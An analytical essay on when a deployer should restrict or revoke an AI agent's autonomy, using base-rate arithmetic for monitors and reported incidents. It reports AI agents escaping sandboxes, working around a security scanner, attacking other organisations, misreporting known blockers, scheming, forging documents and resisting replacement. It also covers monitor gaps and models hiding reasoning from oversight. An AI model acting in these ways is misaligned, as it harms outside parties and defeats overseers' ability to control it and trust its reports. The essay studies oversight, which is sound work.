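The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the crash only up to the first stop, and the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had interfered and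 nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

The DMV imposed a restriction on Cruise after a series of faults, and something close to revocation after a fault combined with missing information. This suggests concealment weighed heavily, but it doesn't show how heavily, because the October crash was also far worse than the earlier ones. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at once.

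A regulator has a practical reason to treat concealment so seriously. The DMV relied on Cruise for much of its knowledge of how the cars behaved, so one misleading account cast doubt on all the others. The software company is in the same position with the 150 reports that nobody checked, but it can reduce that dependence by reading the logs, which the DMV could not easily do.

The case also shows why a deployer needs to ask who concealed what happened. The people who described the crash, not the car, misled the DMV. If an agent's log is accurate but the developer's summary omits the worst part, the fault is in the developer's reporting, and replacing the agent with another model from the same developer would not fix it.

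### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the caution in human systems exists to protect the accused. A person who wrongly loses a clearance may lose their livelihood, so the government must offer a review, and procedural mistakes can undo its decisions. In a February 2026 memo on the website of DOHA, the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals, the General Counsel declared a group of decisions void because the agency that made them had not followed a rule on appointments. The General Counsel also ordered a review of cases decided against individuals, to find any in which they were denied due process.

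An AI agent has no job to lose and no comparable legal right to a hearing. The company can restrict it at any time on the basis of a flag alone, without owing it an explanation. But hearings also help establish what happened, which the company still needs to know. Without an investigation, it might revoke the agent's autonomy for seeming to lie about running tests that had in fact run on a separate build server. The people who depend on the agent also have interests at stake, and an engineer who knows the codebase may be best able to defend it.

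If an agent is easy to replace, a false alarm costs less, which should lower the threshold for revoking its autonomy. Suppose a wrong revocation costs $2,000 instead of $20,000 because an equally able model can take over the product code. If a miss still costs $180,000, the threshold falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and one confirmed act is enough instead of two. This holds only if the replacement is less likely to be unacceptable than the original agent. A model from the same developer may share the cause of the dishonesty, and a model from another developer may simply have a shorter record.

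Unlike a false report by one accountant, a false report by one copy of an AI agent is evidence about all the others, so it makes sense to judge the copies together. The California DMV acted on this principle when it suspended driverless operation for Cruise's whole fleet after a crash involving one car. Having many copies also helps the company judge faster, because it can pool their records, while security clearance officials have only one person's history to examine.

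SEAD 4 treats an old act as less serious partly because people mature, and it also counts counselling and other signs of change. An AI agent does not mature while its weights and instructions stay the same, so a false report from six months ago is as informative about it as one from yesterday, although the company must still weigh the report against all the tasks completed since. A change of model, instructions or tools is therefore a better reason to discount an old act than the passage of time.

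An AI agent's promises and apologies deserve less weight than people give to each other's. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, when a partner who had not lied made a promise, the promise alone raised trust within one round by more than the partner's conduct so far justified. A language model can easily write a convincing promise, and if it keeps no memory between sessions, it will have no record of that promise in the next one. The company should instead find out what has changed in the agent's instructions, tools or training, and then check enough tasks to see whether the change worked.

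## How often monitors err and what a false alarm costs

SEAD 4 bars officials from acting against someone solely because of a polygraph chart. A statistical reason for this is that spies are so rare among government employees that most of the people flagged by even a good lie detector would be loyal. A monitor that checks AI agents for rare misconduct has the same problem.

### The polygraph and the base rate

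The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. The polygraph in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council considered this better than real polygraphs could achieve. The examiner still has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before an employee fails.

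| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the sensitive setting, only about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, about 1 in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. Failing at the strict setting multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by about 51, compared with 5 at the sensitive setting. Since the odds start at 1 to 999, neither result comes close to proof.

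The Council concluded that if agencies use a failed screening test at all, they should use it only to trigger a detailed investigation. Doctors can screen patients with imperfect tests because they usually have a more accurate test for those who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, but at the software company an engineer can compare a flagged report with the log.

An agency can also reduce false alarms by testing fewer people. The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the sensitive setting, that would cut the number of loyal employees who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. A deployer can likewise reserve its most sensitive monitoring for payment code and other work where a missed dishonest act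 would do serious harm.

### A million agent tasks

Suppose a large deployer's agents complete 1 million tasks, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of honest reports, or about 4,000. If all the agents are acceptable and misreport 1 task in 1,000, they also file 1,000 dishonest reports, and the monitor catches 800 of them. About one flag in six is then correct. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check a flag, checking all 4,800 takes 800 hours.

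The proportion of correct flags is much lower for serious misconduct. If it occurs on 1 task in 100,000, there are ten cases in the million tasks. A monitor with the same error rates catches eight and raises about 4,000 false flags, so only 1 flag in 500 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 0.4% to 0.0008%.

Anthropic searched for something far rarer in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for other cases in roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million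 flagged transcripts.

People could not have done the second stage by hand, since it would have taken about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes per transcript. But finding four known incidents is weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers knew about these four before they began. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it reviewed.

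### Published error rates

Anthropic has measured the errors of auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, in several ways. It published the first results in March 2026 and more that August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What auto mode had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
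| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before improvements | 12% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work because it comes from what agents actually tried to do. It is also the least certain, because about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action.

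Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The hypothetical polygraph has almost the same false-alarm rate at its strict setting, but it misses 80% of spies. Although auto mode is a much better test, only about one in 49 of its blocks would stop a dangerous action if one action in 10,000 were dangerous. In that case, a deployer that counted every block against the agent would mostly be counting the classifier's mistakes.

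*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes monitoring on a larger scale, with OpenAI's monitor reviewing tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most roughly one per 20,000 sessions, and none at the highest level. Staff who were deliberately testing the system caused many of the moderate alerts. These figures don't show how often the monitor errs, and OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much misconduct the monitor misses in real work.

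The best sign that the monitor works is that it flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This would suggest that it catches nearly all misconduct only if employees and the monitor noticed cases independently, and employees probably notice the most obvious ones, which are also the easiest for the monitor. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but in 20 million sessions that could still be up to 20,000, mostly in unusual setups. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood in July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this.

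### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total

Claude Code has a counting rule in everyday use. Its auto mode pauses after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and a single approval turns it back on. Users can't change these limits, which Anthropic's documentation still listed in November 2026.

The rule has become milder for runs with nobody present to answer. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when the number of blocked actions reached a limit. Now it still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so reaching the limit has no further effect.

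If wrong blocks were independent, the chance that three given actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause. The agent may be persistently trying to do something dangerous, but according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. This makes three blocks a good reason for a person to investigate, but weak grounds for revoking the agent's autonomy.

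The limit of 20 works more like a lifetime limit, because the total accumulates over the whole session. At a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, an agent that never attempts anything dangerous would reach it after 5,000 checked actions on average.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

Restrictions usually rely on a person to approve what the agent does. Anthropic tested how well people do this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and giving them coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

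Anthropic was making a case for auto mode, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. Engineers may be more careful with a product they maintain. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. They are much more critical of larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

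If engineers approve commands this carelessly, revoking an agent's autonomy by moving it to Ask first may achieve very little, because the agent could still do almost everything it did before, with an engineer clicking "approve" each time. In Claude Code the agent might even get less scrutiny, because manual approval replaces the classifier.

Careless approval also changes when a restriction is worthwhile. For ordinary product code, restriction was the best choice when the probability that the agent is unacceptable was between 1.4% and 33%, assuming approval of merges prevents 80% of the harm. If reviewers prevent only 13.6% of the harm, that range shrinks to between about 7.6% and 10.4%. Below that range, the company should leave the agent unrestricted, and above it, the company should switch the agent off.

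The company would therefore do better to have engineers approve about ten merges a day than hundreds of individual commands. A merge is closer to a plan than to a single command, and engineers can compare it with the test log. The company could also occasionally add a deliberately faulty change to the queue to measure how often its reviewers catch one.

### Pricing a false alarm

Most figures for the cost of a false alarm have to be assumptions. Suppose an engineer costs the company $100 an hour, fixing a bug by hand takes an hour, and reviewing a merge takes six minutes.

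| Response to a flag against an acceptable agent | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the flag | $17 | 10 minutes |
| Approve every merge for a day | $100 | 10 merges |
| Approve every merge for a month | $2,000 | 200 merges |
| Do the agent's work by hand for a month | $20,000 | 200 bug fixes |

A month of full revocation costs ten times as much as a month of approving merges and about 1,200 times as much as investigating the flag. If the company switches to another model instead, it avoids most of the lost work, but the substitute may be unacceptable. A 1% chance of that adds an expected loss of up to $1,800 on ordinary product code, where a miss costs $180,000. The company may also have to rewrite instructions and checks that it designed for the old model.

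Anthropic found that Team and Enterprise users who had adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, forcing these users back to manual approval would cut their output by about a fifth. The true effect is probably smaller, because productive teams may have been more likely to adopt auto mode.

A full stop can also last much longer than the deployer wants. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after an incident it reported in August 2026. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, after several teams had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. That pause was not a false alarm, but a deployer that stops an acceptable agent may need just as long to establish that restarting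 it is safe.

False alarms can also discourage people from reporting problems. Suppose the company's monitor catches 80% of dishonest reports, and engineers notice and report half of the rest, so that 10% go undetected. An engineer whose last report left the team without a useful agent for a month may keep quiet next time. If every engineer stopped reporting, the undetected share would double to 20%. The company would also lose the separate reports it needs to check its monitor the way OpenAI checked its own. Nobody seems to have measured how often staff stop reporting AI agents for this reason.

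### The cost of finding out late

The harm from a miss continues until someone acts on it, which may be long after the monitor raises a flag. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. The monitor accounted for only about a tenth of the delay, so making it faster would have helped very little.

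Those 2.5 hours matter more when agents work faster. The company's coding agent would complete about three tasks in that time. A fleet that completes 10,000 tasks an hour and acts dishonestly on 1% of them would commit another 250 dishonest acts. If the monitor could restrict the fleet immediately, and a person could lift the restriction later, it would prevent many of those acts.

A missed incident can go unnoticed far longer when the search leaves out the records that contain it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of tests that also had internet access. That set contained an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

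### Misconduct that monitors don't see

All these estimates depend on how often misconduct leaves a trace. Rein observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but we wouldn't know about incidents that left no evidence.

Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

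One reason is that models can now do more without writing down the reasoning that many monitors rely on. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

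UK AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, nearly half of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the models were told to escape, the experiment did not measure how often they try to do so in real work.

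If unacceptable agents are better at hiding dishonest acts than acceptable ones, flags can become nearly useless for telling them apart. Suppose the company's monitor catches 80% of an acceptable agent's dishonest reports but only 10% of a persistent deceiver's. It then flags the deceiver on 0.496% of tasks and the acceptable agent on 0.480%, and roughly four in five of the flags against either agent are false. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 2.5 to 1.03. Three flags would raise the company's belief that the agent is a deceiver from 1% to only 1.1%, even though the deceiver acts dishonestly ten times as often.

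Developers face this problem when they argue that few observed incidents mean low risk. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a risk report in which Anthropic treats the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that the risk is low. The argument assumes that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that assumption is wrong, a clean record is much weaker evidence of low risk.

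In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

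Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review's distinction matters to any deployer, because trust that rests on an agent's limited abilities is no longer justified when the agent improves. A clean record with last year's model is then a poor reason to give this year's model the same autonomy, even if the monitor is unchanged.

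### A low threshold for the first response

A less disruptive response than revocation can be justified at a much lower probability that the agent is unacceptable. With careful reviewers, a single unconfirmed flag on ordinary product code raises that probability to 2.5%, above the 1.4% threshold for requiring approval for merges. Even a confirmed act raises it only to 9%, well short of the 33% needed for revocation.

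The monitor flags an acceptable agent about 11 or 12 times a year, mostly by mistake. If the company responds to each flag by investigating it and requiring approval for merges for one day, the flags cost about $1,350 a year. If it instead revokes the agent's autonomy for a month after each flag, the agent spends about half the year without autonomy, which costs roughly $118,000.

Requiring approval while investigating a flag also produces better evidence. The agent continues to work, so engineers can see whether the problem recurs, and the investigation determines whether the flagged act is confirmed. The company can then enter only confirmed acts in its CUSUM total and base revocation on that total. For payment code, where one confirmed act is enough for revocation, the company should keep the approval requirement in place until the investigation is over, however long that takes.

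The first response does little harm only if someone has time to lift the restriction. A fleet that completes 1 million tasks a month produces about 4,800 flags, and if reviewers can clear only 1,000 a month, the backlog grows by 3,800. Many acceptable agents would remain restricted indefinitely because nobody had reviewed their flags. The deployer could let restrictions on low-stakes work expire after a day unless a reviewer extends them, and have reviewers start with the flags on its most sensitive work.

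## What AI developers did when their agents misbehaved

AI developers test their own agents and use them in everyday work before customers do, so they are often the first to see a new kind of misconduct. Few have publicly described how they responded. OpenAI has published the most. It has described a model it paused during internal use, an attack by its agents on another company, and a model it decided not to release. In another case, an outside evaluator advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

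### A pause during internal use

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed staff only limited, monitored use of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains why the company then paused that use.

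Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but under the contest's rules, entrants are supposed to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its environment, which should have had no outside access, and then followed the contest's rules by posting on GitHub.

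OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, so pausing the model could not undo the disclosure. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

In the other case, the model was solving a problem for which other systems had already submitted private solutions. It tried to obtain those solutions, and when a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

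Neither act was clearly dishonest. The model faced two conflicting instructions in the first case, and it hid nothing from the user in the second. A deployer that counted only dishonest acts might have recorded none, yet OpenAI had good reason to pause a model that kept getting past security restrictions. Deployers that have a rule about dishonesty therefore need a second rule about unauthorised actions, whether or not the agent admits to them.

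OpenAI paused the model's internal use after "incidents like these". It has not published how many there were, how many tasks the model had done, or how long the company waited after the first one. It then made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as tasks went on.
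- It added a monitor that reads the whole history of a task and can pause the session.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI's new monitor judges a series of steps together, whereas auto mode in Claude Code judges single actions. This matters because steps that each look acceptable alone can add up to something nobody would approve. When the monitor pauses a session, the user looks at what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore do little harm, but the user wants the task finished, and Anthropic's test of manual approval also suggests that the user's review may be a weak check.

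Before restoring access, OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command never ran.

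OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious evasion of the safeguards. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often.

Replaying past failures is a sensible test, which the software company could copy by giving its agent the same three tasks that ended in false reports. But the agent could pass by luck, because, as OpenAI notes, the model does not always repeat its behavior. If an unchanged agent would repeat each false report half the time, it would pass all three replays one time in eight. Running each task ten times would nearly rule out luck. The company would still learn little about false reports of a different kind, because it would be testing its fix on the failures that prompted it.

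The small number of replays also limits what OpenAI could learn. If the set had contained 20 serious acts and the safeguards had caught all of them, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

The weeks without a serious incident are harder for an outsider to interpret. If serious incidents had been happening about once a week, there would be only a 2% chance of four weeks without one even if nothing had improved. If they had been happening about once every four weeks, the chance would be 37%. OpenAI can work out which rate is closer to the truth, but readers can't without a count of the earlier incidents.

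### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack happened the same month OpenAI published this account. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, describes an attack of about two and a half days involving hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

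OpenAI had caught the long-horizon model's misconduct through monitoring, but it missed a far larger incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, suggests why. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

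Once OpenAI knew, it immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume. Some work restarted under the new controls, and some needed further changes first.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. As of August, the company had not said when the large run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

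The slowdown had another cause besides the attack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had taken no part in the attack, so the pause did not follow any misconduct by the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls it possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

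If failing to restrict a dishonest model would do enough harm, a deployer should restrict the model before its first bad act. OpenAI reached that decision about Astra without quantifying the potential harms.

### California's allegations and OpenAI's account

California's complaint gives one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' systems. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

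California says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Because this is California's report of an admission, it is stronger evidence than an allegation based on inference but weaker than a published count. California also says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents.

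Even if the figure is accurate, it reveals little about how reliable the agents are without the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 1 in 1,250 over 100,000 runs, but 1 in 125,000 over 10 million. The figure also depends on how OpenAI counted incidents. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and it makes sense to record that as one incident if their actions had a single cause. But 80 losses of control with different causes would reflect much worse on OpenAI's testing than 80 with the same cause.

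The number of incidents is more useful for judging whether OpenAI had warning. If many of them happened before July and OpenAI knew about them, it had reason to tighten its testing environment earlier. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, the number mainly measures how much its monitoring had missed. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs, which covers both possibilities, but they require different remedies.

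*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the news site CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but it includes no reply. OpenAI had already addressed part of the case before releasing Astra, when it said that, based on retrospective tests, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers using the released products were at much less risk than the attack suggests.

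That defence also supports California's point that OpenAI removes protections from models while testing them. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, since they learn little about whether a model could attack a target if it refuses to try. But a model without its usual protections needs better containment and closer monitoring than a released one, and by OpenAI's own account, some of these runs had less containment and monitoring than a released model gets.

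California is seeking an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could restrict how OpenAI tests its agents. Revocation would then apply to the developer's testing programme instead of a model. California also acted broadly when it suspended Cruise's whole fleet.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported and OpenAI confirmed on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

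*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. That purpose would have made these faults matter more, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a poor candidate for more autonomy, however able it is.

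OpenAI has not published the standard that the model did not meet. The tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, suggest what that standard might include. They check whether a model respects warnings and automatic reviews, stays out of off-limits systems and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI released the addendum on 26 October, so it had set aside one model rather than the whole GPT-6.1 series.

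GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety findings OpenAI published with it. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a separate section, calling it "blocker deception".

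OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception and, seven weeks later, released a model that was more likely than its predecessor to leave out a known obstacle, which counts as a dishonest act. The two decisions are compatible if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse overall. They suggest that OpenAI compares a new model's general conduct with that of the last released one, and that a decline on a single measure does not block a release. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

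A model that scores about the same as its predecessor may still behave worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so similar scores are weaker evidence of good conduct than they were before. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. A series of models could also get slightly worse with each release without any one of them failing a comparison with its predecessor, much as the TRAP rule failed to catch a slow decline. Comparing each model with a fixed standard as well would prevent this.

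The published weakness is useful to customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for a user's hardest projects, where obstacles are likely to be common. If the software company switched to it, a script that only checked whether "all tests passed" was true would miss the new problem. The script would also have to look for failed commands that appear in the log but not in the model's report.

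OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release, depending on when in October that was scheduled. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake, OpenAI and its customers lost a few weeks' use of a better model. A developer that always has another version in preparation can be strict with the current one without a long delay.

### A possible false alarm about Claude Opus 4

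In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and advised against deploying it to customers or inside the company. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* explains the advice and then gives reasons to doubt it.

Apollo's tests put a model in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. When told to pursue the goal at all costs, the early Opus 4 schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested until then, though Apollo had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also schemed at least occasionally on almost every test where the instructions only mentioned the goal, which Apollo found more worrying. In the most extreme run, it forged legal documents and wrote programs meant to keep restoring its preferred policy after it was replaced.

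Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe, and the programs in that run would probably have failed even in the artificial test. But Apollo's evaluators did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it would have. They also found it hard to predict from such artificial situations how a model would behave in real work, so they decided to err on the side of caution.

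Anthropic released a later version of the model. In Apollo's tests with weak instructions or none, it schemed about half as often as the early version, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With strong instructions, the two versions did not differ significantly. Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was right or overly cautious.

The released version's lower rate shows that the early version could be improved, but not whether the early version would have been acceptable, because the two were different models. Nobody used the early version widely enough to find out, as usually happens when a deployer withholds autonomy.

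The advice could also have been right even if the model was acceptable. Suppose deploying an unacceptable model would have been fifty times as bad for Anthropic as doing more training. Anthropic should then hold the model back if the chance that it is unacceptable is above about 2%, and Apollo's results could easily justify a probability that high. Most decisions to hold a model back at such a low threshold will turn out to be false alarms.

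Apollo mainly regrets how it phrased its advice, which people misunderstood. It now thinks it should have said that everyday users would probably encounter deception, and that Anthropic should investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. Under the revised advice, Anthropic would still hold the model back, but could release it once that work was done. When the software company revokes its agent's permission to merge code, it could likewise write down the conditions for restoring it.

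### Triggers in safety frameworks

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release. OpenAI has two, and neither specifies how many incidents would require OpenAI to withdraw a deployed agent.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets its thresholds by what a model can do. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. A model belongs in the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test.

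OpenAI's thresholds take into account an agent's ability to mislead people undetected but not how many dishonest acts it has committed. An agent that files dozens of clumsy false reports could therefore stay in the lowest tier because it gets caught, below an agent that has never misled anyone but that tests show could do so undetected. Both an agent's record and its ability are relevant to how much autonomy it should have.

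OpenAI's plan for safety incidents requires staff to judge how severe each one is, find its cause and contain it. A serious incident may also require the company to update its published report on a model's risks. The numbers in the framework, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, define severe harm but don't trigger a withdrawal. OpenAI makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence as a whole, much as officials do with security clearances.

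OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework doesn't set a fixed number of dishonest acts that would revoke an agent's autonomy, so presumably neither the act nor the code requires one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI sets out the practices it considers most urgent, but it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

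OpenAI's rules for training and testing come closest to a numerical trigger. Since August, a probable breach of a critical security boundary has set off a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity after a single alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

This rule is easier to defend than a limit of one dishonest act, because it covers far more serious acts and triggers only a pause. OpenAI's separate monitoring of its coding agents raised no alert at the highest level in five months, which suggests the rule should also cause few false alarms. If that monitoring covered 20 million sessions, the true rate of such alerts is probably below 1 in 6.7 million sessions, or less than one pause a month. The new monitoring covers riskier work and may raise more alerts.

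OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes of its new monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. If the system had covered the Hugging Face attack and detected it at the start, the agents might have stopped after about one hour instead of 60. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

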